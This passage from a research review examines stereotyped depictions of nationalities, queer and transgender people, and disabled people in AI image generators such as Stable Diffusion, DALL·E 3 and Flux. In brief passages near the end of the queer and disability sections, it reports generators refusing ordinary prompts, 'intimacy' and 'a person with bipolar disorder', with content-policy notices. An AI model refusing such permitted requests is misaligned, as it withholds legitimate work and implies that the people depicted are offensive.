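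A separate score accounts for how offensive each stereotype is. On this score, depictions of Swedes and Danes were among the least offensive, while those of Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians were the most offensive. SeeGULL has 63 visual attributes for Australians but only one each for about 30 nationalities, which the comparison leaves out. The annotators identified with different nationalities, but all of them lived in the United States.

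A more basic limitation of the threefold average is that some of the listed attributes are often true. The list for Sudanese people includes "dark", and many Sudanese people have dark skin, so an accurate portrait would raise the stereotype count. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that not every attribute is undesirable, and they don't argue for generators with no such associations. Their result shows that the pictures match what people say about nationalities, which includes slurs, clichés and some facts.

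### Prompts that contradict the stereotype

A generator is harder to defend if it keeps drawing the stereotype when the user asks for something else. Jha and colleagues tested for this with three kinds of prompt: the nationality alone ("a Bangladeshi person"), the nationality with a stereotype ("a poor Bangladeshi person"), and the nationality with an attribute that isn't a stereotype of the group ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They compared the resulting pictures using CLIP embeddings.

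For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the pictures from the plain label were closer to the stereotyped set than to the other set. With no tendency either way, the figure would be about 68. Adding "rich" or "poor" to the prompt also made less difference for some nationalities than for others. Rich and poor Bangladeshis looked much alike, while rich and poor Swiss people were clearly different. Across the study, the stereotyped and non-stereotyped sets were especially similar for nationalities from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Users who ask for a rich Bangladeshi are therefore less likely to get what they asked for than users who ask for a rich Swiss person.

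Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP to interpret prompts, so the generator and the measure may share some associations. Examples in Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, don't depend on that measure, because the failures are visible in the images. Stable Diffusion drew dark-skinned faces for "a poor person". When the researchers asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, though some features, such as blue eyes, had changed. Many of the pictures of "a white terrorist" had the long beards that American media associate with Middle Eastern men.

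The researchers also asked for an African man with "his fancy house" and then with "his mansion". Both times, the model drew a simple or broken-down building. When they called the man wealthy, the model put him in a suit but didn't change the house. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a richly dressed man in front of an ornate house, so a complete absence of such pictures online can't explain the model's failure.

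Asking for people "from diverse cultures" made the images of software developers and flight attendants more varied, but not those of terrorists or "exotic" people. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model treats "diverse" as meaning different from white Americans. If so, the phrase could reinforce the stereotypes of terrorists and "exotic" people.

By then, OpenAI's DALL·E had safeguards against bias that made it draw a range of skin tones for occupations, but they hadn't changed the surroundings it drew for a nationality. It still put an African man beside a plainer, more worn house than the one it drew for an American man. When the prompt put both men beside the same house, it drew the house in good condition.

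Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking cases and give few counts for prompts of this kind, so their examples show that a generator can ignore a correction but not how often it does. The comparison across 135 nationalities is better evidence that the problem was widespread in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Six races, 32 occupations and eight attributes

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki examined which races SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, draws for a given role and how varied its faces are when the prompt names a race. They trained a classifier to sort faces into six races and two genders. On SDXL pictures made from prompts that named a race, the classifier's label matched the prompt 88% of the time. It was least accurate on Latino faces.

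SDXL drew 10,000 headshots for each of 32 occupations. White people were the largest group in 24 of them, sometimes by a tiny margin.

| Occupation | Largest group | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| TV presenter | White | 91% |
| Doctor | White | 62% |
| Computer engineer | White | 28% |
| Security guard | Black | 88% |
| Soldier | Black | 57% |
| Garbage collector | Middle Eastern | 38% |
| Sushi chef | Asian | 92% |

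AlDahoul and colleagues emphasise prestige, since SDXL drew mostly white lawyers and professors but mostly Black cleaners, janitors and security guards. Prestige doesn't explain everything, because half the firefighters and just over half the musicians were also Black. A job title can also work like an ethnic label. SDXL drew Asian people more often for "sushi chef" than for plain "chef", where they made up only 2% of the results.

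The researchers also tried eight attributes. White people dominated the pictures for "beautiful", "intelligent", "winner", "parent" and "sibling". Most of the people drawn for "criminal" and "poor" were Black. Middle Eastern people were the most common group for "terrorist", and none of the 10,000 pictures showed a white person.

Their proposed remedy, SDXL-Inc, consists of 12 fine-tuned versions of the model, one for each combination of race and gender, and picks one at random for each picture. The share of doctors shown as white fell from 62% to 17%, and the share shown as women rose from 5% to 50%. With equal shares, each race would make up about 17% of doctors, but the classifier counted 28% as Middle Eastern and 6% as Latino. Its difficulty with Latino faces may explain part of that gap. The share of sushi chefs shown as Asian also fell to 17%, which is right under equal shares but may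 look wrong to someone who wants the picture to fit the context. As an alternative, the researchers had GPT-4 add a random race or gender to prompts that named none, which also made the results much more even.

### Measuring how alike the faces are

Balancing the races doesn't make the people within each race more varied. To measure homogenisation, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per race and converted each face into an embedding. For each picture *i*, they averaged its cosine similarity to the other pictures of the same race:

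sᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over every other picture j.

Here *e* is a face's embedding and *n* is the number of pictures. A score of 1 would mean that all the embeddings point the same way. White faces had the lowest average similarity, and Middle Eastern faces had the highest, at 0.61. In a small sample the researchers checked by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin, and all the women seemed to wear traditional dress.

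The embedding software might distinguish white faces better than others, perhaps because its training data included more of them. AlDahoul and colleagues don't report the same scores for real photographs, which would show how much of the gap comes from the software. Their second remedy, SDXL-Div, provides a partial check. This version of the model, fine-tuned on real faces from the photo site Flickr, reduced the Middle Eastern score to 0.41 and the Latino score from 0.54 to 0.39, so the software can detect variety among Middle Eastern faces when the pictures contain it. The measure covers only faces, so it can't detect when people with varied faces all wear the same robe in front of the same market.

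### What viewers come to believe

AlDahoul and colleagues also ran four preregistered experiments with US residents. Each participant looked at six pictures, answered questions about each one and then estimated a percentage.

| Estimate requested | Uniform set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| White people in an occupation, such as chefs | All white | One person of each race |
| Men in an occupation, such as accountants | All men | Half men, half women |
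| Middle Eastern men who have beards | All bearded | Varying facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All covered | Half covered |

Participants who saw the varied sets gave less stereotyped estimates on all four questions than people who had seen no pictures. The uniform sets made estimates more stereotyped on every question except the one about white people, where the effect wasn't significant. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than from an artist made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt that labelling pictures as AI-generated would protect viewers.

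The researchers treat a lower estimate as less biased, but a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. Someone who sees pictures in which half the women cover their heads could underestimate how many Middle Eastern women do. The questions about individual pictures also drew attention to the feature being estimated. For example, participants described the facial hair of six men just before estimating how many men have beards. The experiments show that six pictures can shift an estimate made minutes later, but they don't show a lasting change in belief or any change in how people treat others.

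*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports another set of five preregistered experiments, with 2,994 US adults, on which pictures people choose. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped. Awareness of the problem didn't stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. If that holds in everyday use, offering fewer stereotyped pictures should reduce biased choices more than warning people would.

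### Traditional dress in DALL·E 3

Because a portrait prompt gives little reason to prefer one kind of clothing over another, Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used prompts that described activities. In February 2025, DALL·E 3 drew a couple cooking at home and a group playing soccer in a public park for each of 208 countries. Traditional dress appeared in most of the pictures of one scene and a substantial share of the other. Its frequency varied with region and national income, and it was especially common in pictures for countries in the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa.

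For the soccer pictures, Alsudais also recorded whether anyone wore clothes that were impractical for the game. A robe on a spectator counted only as traditional, and a business suit on a player counted only as impractical. The distinction matters because traditional dress is easier to defend in a kitchen or a crowd than on a player.

Some of the clothing probably came from prompt rewriting. When Alsudais asked for a Saudi couple cooking, the rewritten prompt added traditional Saudi clothes, a traditional dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen. The word "traditional" was also common in the other rewritten prompts. Alsudais didn't run the original prompts without rewriting, so the study can't show how much the rewriter contributed. Urman and colleagues later ran prompts without rewriting on other image models.

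Alsudais also found that in one scene, CLIP scored pictures with traditional dress as better matches for the prompt. A developer who uses CLIP scores to choose between models or pictures could therefore favour the stereotype unintentionally. The study has no pictures for South Sudan, because OpenAI's system raised a safety flag whenever a prompt named the country.

### Who does what in pictures of several people

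A generator can draw each person plausibly and still assign their roles by stereotype. Reports in late 2025 described "white saviour" images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, in which white people appear as the rescuers of poor people of colour. A tester could check for this pattern by asking for an aid worker from one country helping a child from another, then swapping the countries to see whether the roles in the pictures swap too.

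*BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade, and found that all of them did poorly on pictures of several people. Their mistakes tended to follow social stereotypes, which the study treats as evidence that a lack of training data isn't the only cause. The more advanced models showed less of what the study calls explicit bias, meaning bias when the prompt names an identity. The study covers race rather than nationality, and all eight models are older than Nano Banana Pro, so it doesn't show how today's commercial generators handle a prompt for a Bangladeshi or an Ethiopian.

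### When traditional dress is accurate

Many Saudi men wear a thobe, a long robe, to work, so a thobe in a picture of a Saudi office is not evidence of a stereotype. Banning traditional dress would make such pictures less accurate. A better test is to compare how often a feature appears in the generated pictures with how often it appears in the same scene in real life.

Suppose a generator draws 20 pictures of a Saudi man at an office and 20 of a Saudi man playing soccer. The numbers below are invented, and the "expected" columns give the count that would match real life.

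| Feature | Office, drawn | Office, expected | Soccer, drawn | Soccer, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thobe | 17 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Beard | 20 | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Desert in view | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The thobe is accurate at the office, and 17 of them there is unremarkable. If 75% of the men in such offices wear one, a fair set of 20 pictures will contain at least 17 about 22% of the time. The 12 thobes on the soccer pitch can't be a matter of luck, and the garment is a stereotype there.

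The beards are an example of homogenisation. If 65% of the men have beards, 20 men picked at random would all have beards only about once in 5,500 tries. The deserts are less common than the beards but harder to defend, because the prompt didn't ask for them and the real scenes don't contain them.

The result depends on the expected counts, which are hard to obtain. Photographs from the internet could supply them, but these have biases of their own. Alsudais notes that ImageNet, a collection widely used to train vision software, included many war pictures in its "Iraqi" category. People who live in a country know more about what its offices look like, but a young person in a capital and an old person in a village may give different answers. Jha and colleagues recommend involving the communities concerned in future work.

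One objection to this criticism is that a label such as "Saudi" has to change the pictures in some consistent way to mean anything. If pictures of "a Saudi man" looked just like pictures of "a man", the word would have no effect, and a user who typed it presumably wanted it to show. A textbook publisher who needs one picture for each of ten nationalities can't use a set of 20 Saudi men in which most wear thobes and some don't, because readers will see only one man and need to recognise where he is from.

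But a label can make a feature more common without putting it in every picture. With thobes in 15 of 20 pictures, the Saudi office is still easy to tell from a French one, and the other five men are no less Saudi. SDXL also drew more varied faces for "white" than for any other race, so a label can apparently guide a picture without making everyone look alike. This doesn't fully solve the publisher's problem, because a single picture may need a recognisable sign, but the publisher can ask for a thobe and another user can ask for a soccer shirt, as long as the generator follows the request. The need for regularity can justify a thobe as the default, but not the hut Stable Diffusion drew when Bianchi and colleagues asked for a mansion.

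## How generators draw queer and transgender people

Sexuality and gender identity often aren't visible in a picture. A gay accountant at a desk looks like any other accountant, and many transgender people look like anyone else of their gender. When a prompt names such an identity, generators tend to add markers such as rainbow flags, dyed hair or piercings. This may be partly because people seldom mention in a caption that someone is gay unless the picture is about it, as in a photo of a Pride march, so a model probably learns the word largely from pictures full of flags.

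### Sexualised and distorted pictures

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, tested labels for people who aren't cisgender, meaning that their gender differs from the one recorded at birth. They put words such as "transgender", "nonbinary" and "queer" into ten templates. Some templates were bare ("a transgender person"), and others imitated commercial captions, such as one about people enjoying a public park in summer. For comparison, they also used plain "man", "woman" and "person". DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated four images for each of 231 prompts, and six annotators labelled 984 of the images.

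The annotators saw nudity, or a suggestion of it, in 12% of the pictures for "trans" and "transgender" and 14% of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender or sexuality. Both rates were significantly higher than for the plain words. The rate for "cisgender" was 8%, so the letters "gender" may account for some of the effect. Flags appeared in 18% of the pictures for "queer", and text or symbols in 28% of those for nonbinary labels. The flag count is the least reliable of these figures, because annotators agreed less about flags than about anything else.

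The pictures also had problems that the percentages don't measure. The models often drew two people for "two-spirit", apparently taking the "two" literally, and dressed them in an approximation of traditional Indigenous clothing. For the prompt "Transgender woman at a corporate event", all the women in DALL·E 2's four published pictures were white and had a muscular frame, facial hair or other features that people usually read as masculine. Ungless and colleagues stress that some transgender women do look like this, but they object that the pictures show no others.

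They also asked 35 people who aren't cisgender to rate seven possible fixes, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied).

| Proposed fix | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Train the model on more pictures of non-cisgender people | 5.3 |
| Change nothing | 3.5 |
| Draw the picture, but warn that it may offend | 3.0 |
| Ignore the identity label, but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 |
| Ignore the identity label, and tell the user | 2.7 |
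| Ignore all gender labels | 2.5 |
| Ignore the identity label | 2.0 |

Respondents rated every quick fix worse than doing nothing. They thought ignoring the label would erase them, and some felt a warning on every picture would suggest that being transgender is itself offensive. Thirty of the 35 respondents were white, nearly all lived in Western countries, and all knew something about AI, so the ratings may not hold for other groups.

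### Later tests

In April 2024, Reece Rogers reported in *Wired* on how newer generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's video generator Sora) depict queer people. According to Xtra Magazine, Rogers found that they gave lesbians nose rings and stern expressions, and gay men fashionable clothes and visible abs. Rogers called the result "whitewashed". Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, mention purple hair as another example from the article.

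Taylor and colleagues ran a five-week workshop in which 13 queer artists used DALL·E 3 and the chat model GPT-4. One artist made six pictures with the prompt "a queer person". All six people looked young, thin and rich, and five wore rainbow clothing or pins. Another artist, a lesbian, made 18 pictures with the same prompt and complained that none showed a feminine person.

A third artist gave DALL·E 3 the one-word prompt "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and none of the 19 pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. This is weak evidence by itself, because a generator that drew same-sex couples 5% of the time would produce none in about 38% of sets of 19 pictures.

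In *Exclusive Flux*, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested images of couples on a larger scale. Their basic prompt was "a photo taken with a Nikon Z9 of a romantic couple". They changed one detail at a time, such as the place, nationality or age, and then tried 14 identity labels and descriptions. They generated 160 pictures from each of the 30 prompts and sorted them by how the people looked.

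| Detail added to the prompt | Two women | Two men | At least one nonbinary-looking person | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| "at a Pride Parade" | 10.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 75.0% |
| "lesbian" | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 24.4% |
| "gay" | 0% | 79.4% | 3.1% | 17.5% |
| "queer" | 0.6% | 35.6% | 6.3% | 57.5% |
| "LGBTQ+" | 1.9% | 13.8% | 3.8% | 80.6% |
| "same-sex" | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 82.5% |
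| "non-binary" | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 85.6% |

Excluding the Pride parade, the prompts with no identity label produced 53 same-sex couples in 2,400 pictures (2.2%), and 41 of those couples were women. Same-sex couples are a small minority of all couples, so this default isn't obviously wrong if pictures should match the population, but it is far too low if all kinds of couples should appear equally often. Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that the share should be above zero, and that same-sex couples should be the majority when the prompt asks for them, but they set no exact target.

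The model's failure to follow explicit requests is harder to defend. Asking for a "same-sex" couple mostly produced pornographic pictures of a man and a woman, probably because of the word "sex". Changing it to "same-gender" reduced the pornography, but 92.5% of the pictures still showed a man and a woman. "Queer" worked better, but almost only for men.

The "non-binary" row needs more caution because nonbinary people have no standard appearance. A couple who look like a man and a woman could both be nonbinary. Of the people the researchers classified as nonbinary, about 98% were masculine-looking and wore feminine clothes. That figure partly reflects what the researchers would recognise as nonbinary.

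Across the whole study, 54% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 15% of the men in heterosexual couples. But Vonderhaar and colleagues used Fluxmania V, a version of Flux that a user named Adel_AI shared on CivitAI, so some of the nudity may come from that version rather than the original Flux. In about 97% of Fluxmania V's lesbian couples, both women looked conventionally feminine, the opposite of what the artist found in DALL·E 3. A fix for one generator's stereotype could therefore make another's worse. These rates may not hold for the commercial models of 2026.

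### The pictures in the Cass Review

By spring 2024, stock libraries were selling AI-generated pictures of queer people, and one appeared in the final report of the Cass Review. In 2020, NHS England commissioned this independent review of its gender identity services for children and young people. The final report came out in April 2024, according to NHS England's *Children and young people's gender services*. The picture, on page 233, shows a teenager with short pink and blonde hair. PinkNews' *Cass report used AI-generated image of gender non-conforming child* (2024) reports that readers noticed odd pupils and mismatched jacket buttons.

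404 Media's *Review Used By UK to Limit Gender Affirming Care* traced the picture to Adobe Stock, where it was titled "Non binary teen in school hallway with kids in the background. Generative AI." It was one of a series of 35 pictures in which everyone with pink or purple hair was labeled "nonbinary" and the nonbinary teenagers appeared only with one another. The review's cover, on which a child's fingers seem to merge, also looks AI-generated, but 404 Media didn't trace it to a source.

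The review's team told 404 Media that it had used Adobe Stock images, "some real and some AI". It said it knew the subject was sensitive and had tried to avoid pictures that could identify anyone. The report doesn't appear to state that any of the pictures are AI-generated.

Alejandra Caraballo, an instructor at Harvard, wrote on Twitter that the Cass review had used a fictional idea of transgender people because its team refused to meet real ones. National Review's *Cass Report AI Images* replied that using AI-generated pictures neither shows that the researchers never spoke to real people nor invalidates the research. It also argued that the pictures protect privacy, since an identifiable child could become a hero or a victim in a political dispute.

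National Review is right that a stock picture isn't evidence of a medical review's quality. Privacy is a good reason not to show patients, but it doesn't explain the pink hair, because an invented teenager with brown hair would have protected them just as well. The team may have taken what the stock library offered. PinkNews searched Adobe Stock for "non-binary teenager" and found a wide range of AI-generated teenagers with short pink hair and piercings.

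Sourojit Ghosh, who led the early study of how Stable Diffusion draws "a person", told 404 Media that such pictures could persuade young people that there is a "correct" way to look transgender or nonbinary. Stock libraries could also pass the cliché on to later generators, because a model trained on images of pink-haired people labeled "nonbinary" will learn to associate the two.

### Why an accurate picture may not be recognisable

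Suppose a user asks for one picture of a gay accountant at work. A picture of a man at a desk with no sign that he is gay may be accurate, but the user can't tell whether the system ignored the word "gay". Ignoring such words was the least popular fix in Ungless and colleagues' survey. If the system adds a rainbow pin, the user can see that the word had an effect. The pin is plausible in one picture, but it becomes a stereotype if every gay accountant wears one.

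In the Saudi office example, the solution was to draw thobes about as often as men there wear them, which works because thobes are common enough to make the set recognisable. The rarer a marker is in real life, the more a generator has to exaggerate how often it appears to make the identity visible. If one gay accountant in 20 wears a rainbow pin at work (an invented figure), then 19 pictures in an accurate set of 20 will contain no sign that the man is gay, and a user who generates four pictures will have about a 19% chance of seeing a pin.

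Image generators often use physical features to mark people as transgender. A generator that gives every transgender woman a beard or a heavy jaw leaves out the many who aren't recognisable as transgender. A pin or flag avoids this problem, and a few of the survey's respondents liked it because it doesn't rely on how a person looks. Others called it a "cop out" or worried that it would single people out.

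Queer people do use markers, but they choose when to. The interviewer in Queer in AI's *Don't ask DALL-E to Draw Trans People* (2023) describes visibility as a tightrope act, signalling enough for other queer people to notice but not enough to alert homophobes. Someone who wears a badge at a community event may take it off for work, so how often generators should include markers depends on the scene. A poster for an LGBTQ+ clinic may need an obvious rainbow, while a picture for an article about accountancy may not.

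### Ways to show the identity

One option is to show identity through relationships. A picture of two women having breakfast with their children can depict a couple without a pride flag, though some viewers may take them for sisters or friends. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes LGBTQ+ characters in the video games she designs without ever making their identity central.

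But if the generator adds a partner to show that someone is queer, a user who asked for one accountant gets two people. The method also doesn't work for single people, and it doesn't show whether someone is transgender. A bisexual woman will look straight next to a man and lesbian next to a woman. The generator may also draw the couple incorrectly, as Fluxmania V's results show, or make the partners near-copies of each other. Xtra Magazine reports that a user of Adobe's stock site complained of an "incestuous vibe" in its AI-generated queer couples.

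Another option is to offer several pictures that differ in age, body, dress and setting, with a marker such as a rainbow in only some of them. A user who sees a gay accountant of 60 in a grey suit next to one of 25 with a rainbow lanyard is less likely to conclude that all gay men look alike. This takes more computation, and someone has to choose the mix. The variety also disappears once the user picks one picture, so if most users pick the one with the rainbow, the pictures they publish will be as uniform as before.

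Taylor and colleagues suggest that generators also ask users clarifying questions before drawing people, because users want different kinds of diversity. For the accountant, the question could be whether the picture itself needs to show that he is gay or whether a caption will do so. Respondents to the 2023 survey asked to be able to adjust a person's gender presentation or add a pin after seeing the picture.

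Questions slow everyone down and shift work onto the user. The artist who tried "intimacy" already resented having to adjust prompts to see people like himself. If the system asks only when a prompt names a minority, people who want pictures of that minority will have an extra step that others don't. And a user who knows little about queer people may answer with the cliché. Even so, asking seems the best option for a single picture, because only the user knows what the picture is for. A chat assistant could limit this extra work by asking only when the answer would change the picture and isn't already clear from the conversation.

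None of these options settles what a good picture of a group looks like. Respondents in *Stereotypes and Smut* wanted their communities to help decide this, and *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) offers a way to do it. A community collects 400 photographs that show how it wants to appear. A leader chosen to speak for it then rates about 300 AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5, and researchers train a model to predict the ratings. In tests with three disability communities, these models matched community ratings significantly better than standard measures did.

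That study didn't test the method on queer communities, and it may be harder to apply to them. The method uses one person's ratings to represent a whole group, but queer people disagree about whether they want to be recognisable as queer at all. A scorer could reduce the number of pictures a community dislikes, but the community would still have to decide whose preferences the scorer should learn.

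### Queer artists' use and refusal

The artists in the five-week workshop disliked much of what DALL·E 3 drew, but some found it useful. A textile artist used it to sketch ideas for clients, and a crochet artist used it for reference pictures of minotaurs and fungi. It worked best when they wanted the polished, conventional pictures it tends to make.

That polish was a problem for other artists. One who had made asymmetrical, glitchy work with Midjourney couldn't get anything similar from DALL·E 3. Another asked for a badly drawn catfish and got a polished one with larger brush strokes. Several preferred older models because of their mistakes. For these artists, a generator could draw a wide range of queer people and still be of little use for making queer art. More diversity wasn't always welcome. One artist who was trying to criticise the police objected that DALL·E 3 mostly drew officers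 as women of colour, which she thought made policing look legitimate.

The 15 queer artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed in spring 2024 for the later study were more hostile to generative AI. Eight never used it, six rarely did and one sometimes did. The researchers had also invited people with positive views, but mostly sceptics replied, so this group isn't evidence of how common refusal is among queer artists. The artists' main objections, which better pictures of queer people wouldn't resolve, were that companies had trained the models on artists' work without consent and that employers would use the models to replace artists or put pressure on them.

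Their refusal also complicates the most popular fix in the 2023 survey, training models on more pictures of non-cisgender people. Some respondents already feared that someone could use a labelled collection of such pictures to build software that identifies transgender people. Eddie Ungless told Queer in AI that more data might just mean more pictures of the same few situations. To show ordinary life, developers would need pictures that people have agreed to share for this purpose. One of the interviewed artists has stopped posting art online, partly to keep it out of training data, and doesn't trust companies to respect an opt-out.

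## How generators draw disabled people

When a prompt says only that someone has a disability, generators usually draw a wheelchair. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), nearly 100% of the pictures for "a person with a disability" contained one. Some disabled people do use a wheelchair or a white cane, but others, such as most people with dyslexia or epilepsy, look like anyone else in a photograph.

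### INCLUDE-BENCH

In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) built INCLUDE-BENCH to test how far this holds across models and wordings. Its prompts come in eight versions. One mentions no disability, two use a general word ("disabled" or "impaired"), and five name a condition (blind, deaf, deafblind, mute or mobility impaired). Eight of the 352 prompts add nothing else, as in "photo of a disabled person". Another 96 add a gender, age or race, 96 add a place such as a museum, and 152 add an activity such as reading a book.

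Seventeen models each drew 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 119,680. Fifteen are open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, and the other two are Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. The test leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are harder to see. That is a large omission, since cognitive disabilities are slightly more common among US adults (13.8%) than mobility disabilities (12.2%), according to figures cited in the study.

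Only software assessed the pictures, and no disabled people rated them. One program cut out the largest person in each picture, and another sorted the cut-outs into ten clusters. Qwen3-VL, a model that describes images, then wrote captions and estimated each person's age, gender and race. The table describes six of the clusters by their most common caption words and scenes.

| Cluster | Share of all pictures | Match with disability label | Variety |
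|---|---|---|---|
| Older men in wheelchairs | 12.1% | 0.24 | 1.96 |
| Older women in wheelchairs, often smiling | 10.4% | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| Men, often with blindfolds | 13.6% | 0.20 | 2.69 |
| Young men, with prominent hands | 11.2% | 0.17 | 2.42 |
| Women cooking, cleaning or feeding a baby | 7.7% | 0.16 | 2.22 |
| Young men studying or working | 5.7% | 0.16 | 2.05 |

Each label appears in the same number of prompts, so these figures also show roughly how each label's pictures were distributed across the clusters. About 81% of the pictures for "mobility impaired" and 73% of those for "disabled" were in the two wheelchair clusters, compared with only 15% of those for "impaired". About 35% of the pictures for "blind" were in the blindfold cluster. A cluster can include pictures without its typical object, so these percentages only approximate how many pictures show a wheelchair or blindfold.

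The match column is a CLIPScore, the similarity between a picture's embedding and that of a prompt naming the disability. The variety column is a Vendi score:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. A set of 20 identical pictures would score 1, and a set of 20 with nothing in common would score 20. Most photos of people are fairly similar by CLIP's measure, which may be why all ten clusters score below 3.

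Lichtenberg and colleagues describe a trade-off in which pictures that match their label better are less varied. In the cluster figures, this pattern depends on the wheelchair pictures. The blindfold pictures match their labels fairly well but are also among the more varied.

The people in the pictures were also older. Older white women appeared 19.6 times as often for "mobility impaired" as for prompts with no disability, while young Asian men appeared a tenth as often. Generators rarely draw old people by default, which inflates the first ratio. If, hypothetically, one default picture in 200 showed an older white woman, the share for "mobility impaired" would still be only about one in ten. Disability also becomes more common with age, so an accurate set of pictures should show somewhat older people than the default.

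Another measure draws on the stereotype content model from psychology, in which people judge groups by warmth and competence. People often see disabled people as warm but not very competent. Lichtenberg and colleagues scored each picture on both scales by whether its embedding was closer to phrases such as "friendly" and "confident" or to their opposites. Pictures for "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" scored lowest on both, and adding an activity to the prompt raised their competence scores most. But these scores also come from CLIP, which may link wheelchairs with weakness whatever the picture shows, so even a dignified portrait of a wheelchair user could score badly.

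INCLUDE-BENCH has no pass mark. By its measures, a better set of pictures of blind people would be more varied, have a mix of people closer to the default, and score as high on warmth and competence as pictures of people with no stated disability. A higher CLIPScore isn't necessarily better, because the wheelchair pictures have the highest scores. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) add in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* that common automatic measures often give lower scores to realistic equipment and higher scores to mistakes, such as a Braille display drawn as paper.

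### Why wheelchairs and blindfolds recur

Lichtenberg and colleagues explain the wheelchairs with a theory of stereotypes in which people picture a group by the features that best distinguish it from everyone else, even if few members have them. Suppose 8% of disabled people and 0.1% of other people use a wheelchair (invented figures). Wheelchair use is then 80 times as common among disabled people, so a wheelchair is a strong clue that someone is disabled, even though 92% of disabled people don't use one. A model that learns to connect words with pictures could easily pick up such a clue. The theory fits the results but remains untested, because the study didn't examine any training data.

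It explains blindfolds less well, because blind people don't normally wear them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) acknowledges a similar problem, saying the model had in some cases learned strong associations between blindness or deafness and objects that "may not be wholly representative". Its examples are a deaf scientist, a deaf artist, a blind woman reading Braille and a blind athlete running with a guide. OpenAI calls coverings over the eyes or ears "literal representations" and says they are common in these pictures, but gives no count.

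Covered eyes or ears illustrate the idea of not seeing or hearing, but have little to do with how blind or deaf people live. The word "blindfold" also contains "blind", which may add to the confusion. Some models similarly drew two people for "two-spirit".

### What disabled viewers objected to

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed generated pictures. The study identified 17 kinds of stereotype, and a follow-up, *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), lists many of them. Participants objected to pictures of people who looked sad, lonely or idle, and to pictures that resembled a horror film, a superhero poster or the afterlife. They also disliked outdated or badly drawn equipment. One picture showed a white cane held in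 the armpit, and others focused more on a wheelchair than on the person in it.

INCLUDE-BENCH would miss many of these faults, because a caption that contains "wheelchair" doesn't show whether the chair is modern or an old hospital model. The focus groups could spot the difference, but 25 people looking at selected pictures can't show how often such faults occur.

The participants disagreed about whether pictures should show sadness. Some thought it could be appropriate for a condition such as depression, where sadness is characteristic, while others worried that it would reduce people with the condition to a caricature. The same disagreement came up in the follow-up. A woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful picture as false to her experience and kept trying until she got one that showed anger and stress. An AI reviewer flagged that picture as pitiable, and she disagreed.

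Mack's focus groups suggested showing several different pictures for each prompt. This would partly avoid this choice, since one person with depression could look sad and another could be laughing with friends. The groups also suggested displaying the prompt next to the picture, which would let viewers see whether the user had asked for the sadness.

In the follow-up, 103 Americans, about a third of them disabled, rated DALL·E 3 pictures for a presentation about disability. Many wanted the person to "look disabled", and some thought a disabled person had to be suffering or in need of help. A one-page guide to stereotypes lowered participants' willingness to use stereotyped pictures by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Automatic feedback had no significant effect. It identified no stereotype in 17 of the 50 study pictures in which the researchers had found at least one, and participants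 changed their ratings to agree with wrong feedback more than half the time.

### Psychiatric labels

In the focus-group research, one system responded to "a person with bipolar disorder" with the content-policy notice mentioned earlier. A refusal avoids a caricature, but it also treats the name of an illness as if it were obscene or violent. It implies to people with the illness that an ordinary picture of them may be against the rules. The notice doesn't show whether a blocked word, a classifier or something else caused the refusal.

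Other systems have drawn such pictures, so refusing isn't the only workable policy. For the follow-up, DALL·E 3 drew people with bipolar disorder swimming and at a grocery store. Some participants took the swimmer's two-tone trunks as a symbol of the illness. The researchers found no stereotypes in the grocery store picture, but it got the lowest ratings of any picture in that group, mainly because the person didn't look disabled enough. Pictures of a gay accountant raise the same problem, but a rainbow pin can show that the accountant is gay, and bipolar disorder has no widely used equivalent.

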